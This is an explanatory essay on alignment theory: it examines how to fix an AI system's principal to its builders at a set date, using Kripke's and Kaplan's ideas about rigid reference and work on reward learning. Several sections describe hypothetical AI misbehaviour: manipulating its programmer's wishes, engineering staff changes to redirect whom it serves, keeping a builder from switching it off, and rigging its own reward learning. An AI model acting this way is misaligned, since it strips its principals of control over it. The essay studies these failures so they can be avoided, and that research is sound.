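# Fixing an AI's principal to the people who built it at a set date

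## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the study of how to get an AI system to do what some person or group wants. That person or group is the system's principal, whose wishes or interests the designers intend it to serve. Designers usually identify the principal by a description, such as "the users" or "the people who built this system", but the people who fit a description can change. Fixing the principal at a set date is a proposed remedy. It uses a device from the philosophy of language that permanently ties a phrase to whoever fitted it at one moment, so the principal stays the same even if other people fit the description later.

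Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen build an AI system and finish training it at time t0. They want it to serve them, so they state its goal as "do what the people who built this system want". At t0, "the people who built this system" refers only to Ana, Ben and Chen. A year later, a different team retrains the system and rewrites most of its code. In ordinary English, the new team has built a good part of the system. If the system works out again each day who fits that phrase, it will start to serve the new team, even if nobody has changed the wording of the goal.

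A goal that identifies people by their accounts shifts to other people faster. The system knows its makers mostly through their network accounts, so a designer might settle for the goal "do what whoever uses Ben's account wants". Then Ben leaves and Erin takes over the account. After this routine staff change, the phrase fits her as well as it fit Ben, and it would also fit a thief with Ben's password. Even before t0 the phrase fit more than one person, because Dara, a contractor, sometimes logged in as Ben.

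A description's satisfier is whoever fits it in a given situation at a given time. In both cases the description stayed the same while its satisfier changed.

People commonly identify the principal by role. The rival notions of alignment listed in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) refer to the people served as the system's "users" or "developers". Lawyers do much the same. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that in agency law the principal is the entity for whom the agent acts and who keeps control over it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that Lior would identify an AI agent's principal by looking at who is involved, who supervises and who can directly control what the agent does. Those are sensible tests for a court deciding who pays for an accident, but an AI whose standing goal was to serve whoever passes them would serve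 Erin once she held the account.

### Rigid designators

Philosophers of language can describe precisely what goes wrong with such phrases. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the actual world is the way they did go. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke defined a rigid designator as an expression that designates the same object in every possible world where that object exists. Ordinary names are rigid designators. "Hesperus", for example, is an old name for a bright body in the evening sky, which is in fact the planet Venus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* contrasts this name with the description "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky", which also picks out Venus. If cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, the description might have picked out Mars, but "Hesperus" would still have been a name for Venus.

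"The people who built this system" works like the phrase about brightness. If Erin had taken Chen's job from the start, the phrase about builders would have referred to Ana, Ben and Erin.

Kripke was mainly concerned with what might have happened, while the designers worry mainly about what will happen next. Rigid designation can be extended to cover time, though according to the encyclopedia some philosophers urge caution about the analogy. On a night when a passing comet outshines Venus, "the brightest object in the evening sky" refers to the comet, but "Hesperus" still refers to Venus. Erin's arrival at Ben's keyboard is a similar change. A phrase meant to pick out Ben must keep referring to him over time as well as across possible worlds, which is why the proposal needs a date.

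A description can still help to set up a rigid designator, as Kripke showed with the metre. If someone defines one metre as the length of a certain stick S at a time t0, the definition can be read in two ways. On the first reading, "one metre" is a synonym for "the length of S at t0", so if somebody had heated the stick beforehand, a metre would have been longer. On the second, which is Kripke's, the speaker uses the stick to pick out a length, and "one metre" names that length from then on, so a heated stick would not have been a metre long. The description fixes the reference but is not part of the meaning. To rigidify a description is to use it in this second way, to refer to whoever satisfies it in the actual world and, for present purposes, at t0. Kripke mentions in a footnote that the philosopher David Kaplan proposed an operator for this, called "dthat".

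In the example, this gives a name, say P, to the people who in fact built the system by t0, namely Ana, Ben and Chen. If Ben had never joined, P would still include him, even though he would have built nothing. P also refers to the same three people after the new team's rewrite.

### World models and ontological crises

The example so far assumes that the system knows who Ben is. But the system relies on a world model, an internal account of what exists and how it behaves, which it built from data and will keep revising. A goal can guide the system's choices only through something in that model.

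Suppose that at t0 the model treats every account name as one person. This assumption is crude but good, because it predicts that messages from Ben's account will arrive in office hours, in a steady style, from somebody who remembers yesterday's conversation. The model has an entry BEN, and the goal attaches to it, along with ANA and CHEN. Then Ben's account is active in two cities at once, and it approves code changes at three in the morning, within a second of their arrival. Eventually the system finds a better model, in which accounts are channels that various senders use. Ben uses his account on most days, a contractor named Dara uses it on some, and an automated program that Ben set running uses it at night. The new model predicts far more, but nothing in it corresponds to the old entry BEN. It represents Ben, Dara, the program and the account separately, and the goal was not about any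 of these as such.

Peter de Blanc named this predicament in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its original goal is no longer well defined in the new one. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so if the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined, it can no longer tell which states are good. Formally, its utility function assigns a number to each state of the old ontology O₀, but assigns nothing to the states of the new ontology O₁ until something translates them into states of O₀. De Blanc offered one translation method, which he called ad hoc and which covers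 only simple models.

The problem is probably not remote, though examples from physics make it sound that way. *Ontology identification*, a LessWrong page about an imaginary AI that maximizes the amount of diamond in the universe, argues that designers would run into the problem long before their system discovered any new physics, because a learning system will first find more efficient ways to represent familiar things. A discovery about shared accounts would be similarly ordinary.

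The same page describes what happens if nobody handles the change. The agent in its example defines diamonds as arrangements of basic carbon atoms and can only consider universes made of such atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it concludes that it must live in a classical universe where a gigantic computer made of atoms feeds it quantum-looking data. It then tries to make diamonds in that universe. In effect, it cares only about the small share of possibilities in which its old vocabulary still applies. The counterpart in the office would be a system that can serve only a one-person BEN, and so bases everything it does on the remote chance that a single, very strange person is behind all of that account's activity.

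An agent can avoid such crises if its goal is stated purely in terms of its raw inputs. De Blanc notes that these inputs stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their source, so the goal needs no translation. A designer could say "carry out whatever instructions arrive on this channel" without specifying who or what is at the other end. De Blanc rejects the approach because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, for which any input signal is only a proxy. The approach is even worse for choosing a principal, because Erin inherits the channel and the agent would obey whoever controls it.

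### The proposal and its test

The proposal is to make the AI's principal the individuals who actually fit the description "the people who built this system" at t0, and to keep them as the principal even if other people fit the description later. Their opinions can still change. If Ana, one of the builders, changes her mind next year, the system should follow her new view.

The proposal depends on whether a reference fixed at t0 survives a change in the model that represents its referent. Rigidity alone does not settle this. When Kripke asks what might have happened to a table, he already has the table in his hands, and he argues that we can simply stipulate that we mean this table, without listing qualities that would identify it in other possible worlds. He separates such questions from questions about what we might find out. If Nixon turned out to be an automaton, that would be a discovery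 about the actual world, and would not bear on whether Nixon, given that he is human, could have been something else. The system's trouble with Ben's account is also a discovery about the actual world.

A term can be rigid in one of these respects but not the other. "Phosphorus" was a name for a body in the morning sky, and astronomers learned only by observation that Phosphorus and Hesperus are one planet. Since they are one planet, they could not have been two, but for all the early astronomers knew, they were. If rigidity has to hold across everything a thinker cannot yet rule out, then it is "hard to see whether there are any rigid designators", as Fitting and Mendelsohn put it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An AI that spreads its belief over several hypotheses (candidate world models) is in the same position as the early astronomers. The stored name BEN refers to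 a man under one hypothesis and to two people and a program under another.

People do manage to keep track of what their names refer to when their model of the world changes, which is some reason for hope. Kripke calls it a scientific discovery of great moment that tables consist of molecules, yet people still knew which objects were tables. The two names for Venus also kept their reference when people discovered that they named a single planet. But those were easy cases. The table was still there to touch, and merging two entries into one leaves no doubt about which object either name referred to. Splitting one entry into several is harder, because the old model had no place for Dara and so left her status open. If the night-time sender turns out to be an AI agent, even counting the candidates is difficult. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that such agents have little physical continuity,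 so it is an open question what makes one agent distinct from another or the same agent over time.

The designers also cannot simply tell the system to ask them when it is unsure. *Ontology identification* considers that fallback and finds that it has the same problem. The system's concept of a programmer is defined in terms of the old model too, so a system that cannot locate its programmers in the new model cannot identify whom to ask. This is the central difficulty for fixing a principal, because the goal is defined entirely in terms of the people the system must find.

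### Where the idea comes from

No published AI design appears to use Kaplan's operator, under that name, to fix a principal. The explicit proposal is reconstructed from ideas that people have proposed separately, several in online discussions of AI goals.

The proposal rests partly on a worry about goals whose target can move. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI with the instruction "Do what I want". Its utility function gives 20 points if the programmer weakly wants some scarce thing and gets 20 units of it, and 60 points if the programmer strongly wants something else and gets 30 units of that. The AI does best by altering the programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it. Yudkowsky compared this with two calculators. One computes 2 + 3. The other computes what it will itself display when someone presses those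 keys, so whatever it displays is correct. His example has a fixed person whose wants can change, but "whoever uses Ben's account" has a similar problem, because anyone who ends up with the account becomes the right answer.

A reader's comment under that essay comes closest to the idea of a set date. It concerns coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The reader asked whether the AI should work this out once, from the people alive when it is first switched on, or keep recalibrating as humanity changes. This is the same choice between a fixed date and a moving one, but with all of humanity as the principal.

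Yudkowsky also mentions rigid designation, but in connection with moral words. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he reports that several philosophers had likened his account of words such as "fair" to rigid designation, but says he doesn't see it that way. So his essays provide a motive for the proposal, but he does not endorse it in them.

*De dicto and de se reference matters for alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the philosophers' distinctions to AI values. If Jamal wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county, he may want a particular woman (the *de re* reading) or whoever holds the title (*de dicto*). The post asks how an AI that learns values by watching people would interpret their concern for humans. It is sceptical of the *de re* reading because an AI would hardly believe that people had picked their own species by chance, and because values made of bare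 pointers to individuals would be harmfully rigid, even fanatical. The first objection does not apply to designers who state outright that they mean Ana, Ben and Chen, but the second has some force. The post recommends recording where each belief or value came from, since an agent that has forgotten why it holds one cannot sensibly reconsider it. A system that stored only the name BEN, and not what Ben did to earn a place on the list, would have no basis for deciding how to respond if Dara began using the same account.

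Existing designs aim for the same effect in other ways. PreDCA has the AI look for its makers separately within each hypothesis it considers, and QACI is meant to locate a person through a recorded piece of data.

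## Deciding which changes the fixed reference must block

Before fixing a reference, the designers need to know which changes it should withstand. Other people may come to fit the description, as when a new team rewrites the code or Erin takes over Ben's account. The original builders may later want something different, as when Ana changes her mind. The AI may also cause either change, by getting its builders replaced or by influencing Ana until she asks for something easier.

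Both changes are more dangerous when the AI is involved in making them. A staff change redirects the system by accident, and the result may be harmless. But a system that can choose how it is redirected will pick the change that scores best under its goal, and if the designers block the obvious ways of doing this, it will look for others.

### An AI that changes its orders

The "Do what I want" machine in *Morality as Fixed Computation* changes a person's wishes. Its utility depends both on what the programmer wants and on what exists:

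| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

Here X is the scarce thing and Y is iron. The programmer starts out weakly wanting X, so supplying iron alone scores 0. The AI scores higher by obtaining X, and highest by first making the programmer crave iron and then supplying it.

The problem is that the machine judges each possible future by the wishes that exist in that future. A future in which a programmer craves iron and has plenty of it therefore counts as a complete success, just as any display counts as correct for the calculator.

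Yudkowsky considers several repairs and rejects them all. If the designers cap the utility so that a strong wish counts no more than a weak one, the AI still has a motive to implant whichever wish it is surest of satisfying. If it has a 50% chance of obtaining X and a 99% chance of obtaining iron, it will prefer a programmer who wants iron. If the designers forbid it to modify the programmer, it can't talk to the programmer either, since talking to people modifies them. If they forbid particular methods, a very capable AI will search for methods nobody thought to forbid.

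An AI could get the same 60 points without changing anyone's wishes. Suppose its goal is "do what the people who built this system want", and it works out again each day who those people are. Ana, Ben and Chen weakly want X, while a team of engineers elsewhere strongly wants iron. The AI advises the company to hire the engineers to rewrite its code. Once they have done so, they fit the description, and Ana's wishes no longer count even though they haven't changed. The table still applies if "programmer" now means whoever fits the description.

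This route is probably easier than Yudkowsky's, which requires extraordinary powers of persuasion, or something worse, to make someone crave iron. If the goal refers to "whoever uses Ben's account", the AI only needs an administrator's permission to reassign the account to somebody who asks for easy things.

Fixing the people prevents this. If the AI scores outcomes by what Ana, Ben and Chen want, no matter who else later works on the code, it gains nothing by hiring the iron enthusiasts. But fixing the people doesn't make Yudkowsky's original machine any safer. That machine serves one programmer throughout, so its principal was in effect already fixed, and it still has a reason to alter that person's wishes.

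### Later wishes and wishes at t0

The goals "what the builders at t0 come to want" and "what the builders at t0 wanted at t0" both fix the people, but only the second also fixes their wishes. Under the second, the AI must score every outcome by the top row of the table, because the programmer wanted X at t0. Iron scores 0 even if the programmer now craves it, so the AI gains nothing by implanting the craving.

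A reader proposed this repair in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, suggesting that human values be defined by things that happened before the AI started running. The reader called it a fairly obvious fix and complained that Yudkowsky was wrong to say no patch would work. The reader seems right on the narrow point, since the repair does remove the AI's reason to create wishes that are easy to satisfy.

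But if Ana discovers next year that she was badly mistaken about something, the system will carry on serving the view she has given up. Another reader, Tom McCabe, warned against this by asking whether somebody born in 1800 and brought to the present should refuse to hear modern arguments against slavery. But McCabe had also described the opposite danger. If some outside power reprogrammed everyone to like murder, an AI that recalibrated to people's current preferences would start helping them murder each other, even though it had played no part in changing their minds.

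A compromise is to let the builders' standards at t0 decide which later changes of mind should count. Yudkowsky takes roughly this position in the comments, where he treats a person's values as a starting state that includes rules for its own revision. He accepts learning a new fact as a way for his values to change, but not receiving a drug. A commenter objected that he would surely distrust an AI that persuaded him using only true facts. He agreed that he wouldn't trust some AIs to tell him true facts, because a superintelligence could search an enormous number of possible sequences of arguments for one that led to the conclusion it chose. His tentative answer was to consider all the sequences together and see how far their results cohere. In principle, the AI could then no longer steer the result by choosing a sequence, since the result would depend on what Ana was like at t0 and not on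 which arguments she actually heard.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) offers another way to allow some changes but not others. In its example, an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that tells it nothing about what the message would otherwise have been. A designer could similarly refer to what the builders would have come to want if the system had never run. The drawback is that if the system's results give Ana an excellent reason to change her mind, her new view doesn't count, because the imaginary Ana never learns anything from the system.

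The options compare as follows:

| The AI's goal is to do what... | Other people come to fit the description | A colleague changes Ana's mind | The AI changes Ana's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| whoever fits the description wants | It follows the newcomers | It follows her new view while she fits | It follows her new view while she fits |
| the builders at t0 come to want | No effect | It follows her new view | It follows her new view |
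| the builders at t0 wanted at t0 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| the builders at t0 would have come to want without the AI | No effect | It follows her new view if she would have reached it anyway | No effect |

The proposal to fix the principal but let the builders' opinions change is the second row. Its weak point is the last column.

### When an AI has a reason to interfere

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact test for this kind of weakness. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. One node, D, is the agent's decision, and another, U, is its utility. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if it would matter to its utility which value its decision gave to X, leaving aside everything else the decision does. Formally, for every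 optimal policy π*,

E[U with X as decision d would make it | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes],

where E is the expected value when the agent follows π*. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from D through X to U. Without the chain there is no incentive, whatever the numbers. With it, some choices of numbers will produce one.

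Let S stand for the people who fit the description later and W for what the builders want later. The AI's decisions, D, can affect both. If the AI's goal, U, is to do what whoever fits the description wants, a chain runs from D through S to U, so the AI may have a reason to replace people. Fixing the people removes the arrow from S to U but leaves a chain from D through W to U. Referring to the builders' wishes at t0 removes that chain too, because nothing the AI decides now can affect what Ana wanted then.

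Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility from a user's clicks. Posts can affect clicks by changing the user's opinions, so the system may have a reason to make the user more emotional, and hence more predictable. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the real user's opinions, but still has a reason to offer posts that the original user would have liked. The model must predict the original user's clicks, without including the effects of posts the user has already read. A record of Ana's wishes at t0 needs the same care, because if it draws on conversations in which the system had already influenced her, it will include the effects of that influence.

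The test also explains why Yudkowsky found the problem so hard to patch. Suppose the designers want the AI to follow Ana's later views without giving it a reason to shape them. They have to remove an arrow from the chain that runs from the AI's decisions to Ana's wishes to the AI's utility. Removing the first arrow means the AI can't talk to her, and removing the second means it ignores her new views. The envelope trick avoids this by using a different variable, the wishes she would have had, but then the AI no longer follows Ana's actual wishes.

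Fixing the goal entirely at t0 stops the AI from succeeding merely by changing whom or what it serves, but it doesn't remove every reason to interfere with people who can get in its way. Suppose Ana changes her mind and goes to switch the system off. Whether the AI achieves its goal now depends on her behaviour, which the AI can influence through her wishes. It has no reason to make her want iron, but it may have a reason to keep her content or away from the switch. The same applies to a new team that could retrain it.

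Everitt and colleagues point out that their diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and that the designers must already know the causal relations. The definition also doesn't cover side effects, so an AI with no reason to change Ana's mind could still change it by accident.

### Learning that the AI can't steer

So far the AI has known what its principal wants. In practice it would have to find out, and an AI that learns its goal while pursuing it may be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues study such an agent. For every complete history h of actions and observations, its learning process ρ assigns a probability to each possible reward function R. The agent also has a prior ξ, which assigns probabilities to different environments μ, each of which gives the chances of each observation after any sequence of actions.

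They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles the probabilities of the reward functions, so that all the agent can do is find out which environment it is in. There must be a rule η, giving probabilities of reward functions for each environment, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

Unriggability is a weaker condition. It requires that, from any point in the history, the agent's final reward function, averaged over what might happen, be the same whatever policy the agent adopts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that updates its beliefs properly can't expect to shift its beliefs about the environment in a chosen direction. An unriggable process may still be influenceable, but if the set of environments can be enlarged, there is always an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward functions.

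Their running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and who settles the question by asking one parent. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. What matters is what the child believes about the parents:

- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child gets 10 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father, so choosing whom to ask is choosing a career. Even if asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career is right, the child will ask her and get 9.
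- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. Asking either one gives an expected reward of 5.5. But it is still influenceable, because in the case where the parents would disagree, the career depends on whom the child asks.
- If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one simply reveals which career is right.

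The weaker condition isn't enough for safety. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, with the goal that its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that whichever side it plays, its goal is for the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

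Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares, where the mother's answer counted as the truth. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent learned not to ask, because while it remained officially uncertain, it could go for the banker's money and credit itself with an expected 4.9 points. Its true score was −0.1. An agent using the envelope method went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9. An experiment this small can't show how often large systems would behave like the ordinary agent, but it does show that an agent can raise its own expected score by not finding out whom or what it should serve.

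A reference to whoever had built the system by t0 can meet the stronger condition, because nothing the system does later can change who those people were. The rule η would map each environment to the reward function for serving the system's builders in that environment. In Armstrong and colleagues' envelope example, which makes the same point, an agent that must maximise the reward somebody wrote there an hour ago has an uninfluenceable goal, if it obeys properly. If the agent must instead maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can influence its goal by writing the reward itself.

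This assumes that every environment to which the AI's prior gives any weight settles who the builders were, or at least gives fixed probabilities for it, and that those weights don't depend on what the AI decides to do. The formal definition of an environment covers only what the AI will observe, so a past in which Chen wrote the code and one in which Erin did could count as the same environment if the AI could never tell them apart. The designers would therefore have to include the builders' identities in the hypotheses. The AI must also not treat its own actions as evidence about the past. If it took its decision to obey Erin as a sign that Erin had built it, it could choose its principal after all. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an agent's actions never count as evidence about the past, but a real system might reason differently.

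Choosing the end of training as the set date settles nothing in advance if the system was already influencing its builders during training. An uninfluenceable process can still give the wrong answer. For example, an AI that is certain from the start that Dara was one of the builders will serve her even if she wasn't, and no evidence will change that.

The builders' later wishes don't meet the condition. If Ana will want X after reading one report and Y after reading another, an AI that chooses which report to show her is like the child choosing which parent to ask. But Armstrong and colleagues allow a reward function to depend on the whole history, so a designer could meet the condition by writing Yudkowsky's entire table as one reward function. The process would be uninfluenceable because the AI would have nothing left to learn, yet the AI would still implant the craving for iron. The condition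 is a safeguard only if the designers treat Ana's wishes as part of what the AI has to learn.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger condition requires designers to get a great deal right in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers may also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in a way the machine can use, a problem the paper leaves unsolved. For "the people who built this system", this is the problem of finding Ben again in a revised world model.

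### The same move in the theory of value

Philosophers have argued about a similar repair to theories of what is good. In *Dispositional theories of value*, an essay from 1989, David Lewis (1999) proposed that values are exactly the things we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. This seems to make values depend on what we happen to be like. Lewis considered whether his theory implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, and answered, "Not quite – but it comes too close for comfort."

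Rigidifying the definition, so that it refers to what we, *as we actually are*, are disposed to value, seems an easy way out. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, compares the two kinds of definition using *The Simpsons*. Suppose everyone's sense of humour had been different and nobody had been disposed to laugh at the programme. If "funny" means whatever amuses people as they are in the situation under discussion, it would not have been funny. If "funny" means whatever amuses us as we actually are, it would still have been funny, and those people would have failed to see that. López de Sa prefers the first, flexible reading for both "funny" and "good", and takes Lewis to agree.

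Lewis objects that rigidifying hides the worry without removing it, since we can raise the worry again by talking about the definition itself. If we had been disposed to value cruelty, we would have rigidified *those* dispositions and called cruelty good with just as much confidence. Likewise, if Erin had been on the team instead of Chen, the AI would be tied to Erin just as firmly, and nothing in the fixed reference would show that she was the wrong person.

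The best reply is that rigidifying solves a narrower problem, which is the one the designers have. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, considers people who come to approve of torture for fun, perhaps because of a change in the atmosphere. If "wrong" means whatever people disapprove of at the time, torture becomes permissible. If it refers rigidly to the dispositions of suitable people at a particular time, torture stays wrong and the later people are depraved. On Vallentyne's account, those dispositions only pick out a feature of actions, such as causing needless pain, and people's later reactions don't affect whether an action has it. An AI with such a standard would gain nothing, by that standard, from making people approve of torture. Lewis's objection still applies to the choice of starting point, so the designers need independent reasons to think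 that t0 is a good date and that Ana, Ben and Chen are the right people.

Rigidifying also has a drawback that López de Sa emphasises. On the flexible reading, it is necessarily true that we would desire good things if we reflected properly and didn't suffer from weakness of will. On the rigid reading, people whose dispositions had changed might reflect carefully and still not desire what the word "good" refers to. A system that served the builders' wishes as of t0 could likewise end up working hard for Ana, Ben and Chen on something none of them wants any more. Fixing only the people avoids this, but it leaves the AI with a reason to influence what they want.

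## How to write the reference and what the machine then stores

The designers need a phrase that keeps referring to Ana, Ben and Chen even if other people work on the system later, and they need something inside the system that preserves the reference. *Demonstratives* (Kaplan, 1977) develops a logic that solves most of the first problem and shows why the second is harder. The logic covers indexicals, which are words such as "I", "here", "now" and "actual" whose reference depends on the situation in which somebody uses them.

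Kaplan evaluates each sentence relative to a context and a circumstance. The context, c, is the situation in which somebody uses the sentence, and it supplies a speaker, a place, a time (c_T) and a world (c_W). The circumstance is the time t and the possible world w under discussion. Suppose Ana says at t0, "If we had hired Erin, she would be running the project by next year." The context supplies Ana as the speaker, t0 as the time and the actual world as the world. The circumstance is next year, in a world where they hired Erin.

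### Resetting the world and the time

Some expressions send evaluation from the circumstance back to the context. Slightly simplified, Kaplan's rules for three of them are:

- "Actually φ" is true at (t, w) if and only if φ is true at (t, c_W).
- "Now φ" is true at (t, w) if and only if φ is true at (c_T, w).
- dthat[α] refers at (t, w) to whatever α refers to at (c_T, c_W).

So "actually" resets the world but not the time, "now" resets the time but not the world, and dthat resets both.

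In the table below, the designers write each phrase at t0 in the actual world, @. A builder at a given time is anyone who has written part of the system by then. By t1, a year later, Erin has taken over Ben's account and rewritten some of the code. In the other world, w, Erin had Chen's job from the start, and Dara joined the team during the following year.

| Phrase, written at t0 in @ | @ at t0 | @ at t1 | w at t0 | w at t1 |
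|---|---|---|---|---|
| the builders | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana, Ben, Chen, Erin | Ana, Ben, Erin | Ana, Ben, Erin, Dara |
| the actual builders | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana, Ben, Chen, Erin | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana, Ben, Chen, Erin |
| the builders now | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana, Ben, Erin | Ana, Ben, Erin |
| dthat[the builders] | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana, Ben, Chen |

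"The actual builders" still includes Erin at t1. This is easy to overlook because the stock examples, such as "the actual tutor of Alexander the Great", concern what might have been and don't involve change over time.

The word "now" provides most of the protection against redirection by hiring. Every future the system can bring about from t0 onwards shares the same past, in which Ana, Ben and Chen built it, so "the builders now" refers to them in all of those futures. "Actually" makes a difference only when the system considers a different past, for instance if Ana asks how it would have treated her had Erin been on the team. Used alone, "actually" can leave the system open to redirection. Applied to next year, "the actual builders" refers to whoever really will have built the system by then, and the system's own advice about hiring may help determine who that is.

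A designer can replace dthat with ordinary English, as long as it includes both "actually" and "now". Kaplan proves that dthat[α] always has the same meaning as "the individual that is actually now α".

The designers could also write in an explicit date. Kaplan's language has no operator for this, but one is easy to add: "as of d, φ" is true at (t, w) if and only if φ is true at (d, w). If d is t0, the dated phrase has the same row in the table as "the builders now". The two phrases can differ when the system reads them later, because the explicit date means the same at every reading and "now" may not. Kaplan mentions the recorded message "I am not here now" on an answering machine, in which "now" refers to the time when a caller hears it, not the time of recording. A goal stored in a file is also a recorded message. If the system treats each reading of the file as a new use of "now", "the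 builders now" includes Erin by the second year.

The reference has to use a calendar date, however, because "the end of training" is a description that will fit a later moment if Erin's team trains the system again. A dated phrase still needs the word "actually", because nobody can write down a label for the actual world as they can for 1 March.

### A team or its members

Kaplan's language has only singular terms, so the plural phrases in the table go beyond his rules. Taken literally, those rules let "the builder" refer to somebody only if exactly one individual fits. Three people built the system, so dthat[the builder] refers to nobody. dthat[the user of Ben's account] also refers to nobody, because both Ben and Dara were using the account before t0. Kaplan compares this kind of failure to pointing at two intertwined vines and saying "that vine".

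One solution is to treat the team as a single thing. The phrase dthat[the team that built this system] refers to the same team at every time and in every world. But "is a member of" is an ordinary predicate, which the system evaluates at the time under discussion. If Chen leaves and Erin joins, the phrase still refers to the same team, which now includes Erin but not Chen.

To fix the members, they can put both operators inside the condition for membership. The system then serves every x for which the following holds:

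Actually now (x is a builder).

Kaplan points out that any formula of this form has a "stable content", which means that in a given context it is true in every circumstance or in none. Erin fails the condition at t1 because she wasn't a builder at t0 in the actual world. Ben meets it even in a world where he never joined.

Alternatively, the designers can name each person separately. In his later "Afterthoughts" on the essay, Kaplan considers a speaker who says, "You, you, you, and you can leave, but you stay". He concludes that each "you" needs its own intention to pick somebody out and its own symbol in the logic. Likewise, the designers must name each builder on a list separately, and the list's accuracy depends on what they know. If Dara wrote some of the code while logged in as Ben, the condition covers her even if nobody else ever finds out, but a list of three names leaves her out.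 I would not call the condition safer, though, since anyone who slips in a line of code before t0 becomes part of the principal.

Either way of fixing the members assumes that a person at t1 can be the same individual as a person at t0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think individuals exist only for an instant. On that view, "Ben" applies to a series of momentary stages linked by similarity or causation. This describes an access log fairly well, though it may sound far-fetched for people. A system whose model consists of login sessions doesn't represent Ben as a lasting individual, so somebody must decide which sessions to link before any phrase can refer to him rigidly.

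### What each phrase contributes

Suppose that Ben was the lead builder. "The actual lead builder" and dthat[the lead builder] both refer to Ben in every world where he exists, but in different ways. Martí and Martínez-Fernández (2019), in *On 'actually' and 'dthat'*, explain the difference by treating what a sentence expresses as a structure with parts. In "dthat[the lead builder] is tired", the parts are Ben himself and the property of being tired. In "the actual lead builder is tired", Ben is replaced by a descriptive condition, which selects from each world the individual who is lead builder in the actual world.

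If the same individuals exist in every world, this doesn't change which sentences are true in which worlds. A machine that stored only a table of whom to serve in each possible situation would store the same table in both cases.

The phrases can differ in a world where the person they pick out doesn't exist. On Martí and Martínez-Fernández's account, "the actual tutor of Alexander" can refer only to individuals in the world under discussion, so in a world without Aristotle it refers to nothing. The dthat version still refers to Aristotle, so "dthat[the tutor of Alexander] exists" is plainly false there. They add that whether "the actual tutor of Alexander exists" has a different truth value depends on how a logician treats terms that refer to nothing.

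The analogous choice about times in an AI's goal could matter a great deal to Ben. If "the actual builders", even with a date added, covers only people who are alive in the outcome being scored, the system would score an outcome in which Ben is dead by the wishes of Ana and Chen alone. If Ben is the hardest of the three to please, his death would improve the score. With dthat, he stays on the list, and his unmet wishes can still count against the outcome. Kaplan's own logic avoids the problem even for "actually", because its variables range over all individuals, whether or not they exist in the circumstance under discussion.

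The word "the" also needs care. Martí and Martínez-Fernández imagine a world in which Pat is the only one of the actual world's people to exist. They argue that "the only actually existing person" should refer to Pat there, although it refers to nobody in the actual world, which contains billions of people. By the same reasoning, "the actual builder" refers to nobody at t0, when there are three builders, but refers to Ben in a world where Ana and Chen were never born. On this view the phrase isn't rigid, whereas with dthat it would refer to nobody in any world.

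### A machine that does not know which world it is in

Soames (2023), in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*, uses the difference in content to argue that names don't mean the same as "actually" descriptions. If history had gone slightly differently, people could still have believed that Aristotle was a philosopher. But if "Aristotle" means "the actual teacher of Alexander", that belief is partly about our world, @. Braun (2003), reviewing Soames's work, writes that people in another world could then share our belief only by having a belief about our world, which would be extremely difficult for them.

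Using dthat avoids this objection, because the content is just Aristotle, with no mention of any world. But Soames thinks it has a serious drawback, because it brings back Gottlob Frege's puzzle about how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be news to anyone if each name contributes only the planet Venus.

*Actually-Rigidified Descriptivism Revisited (2012)* defends "actually" descriptions by arguing that "actual" is an indexical, so beliefs containing it are egocentric. A person can think about "this world" without being able to tell it apart from others, much as a lost walker can think about "here" without knowing where that is.

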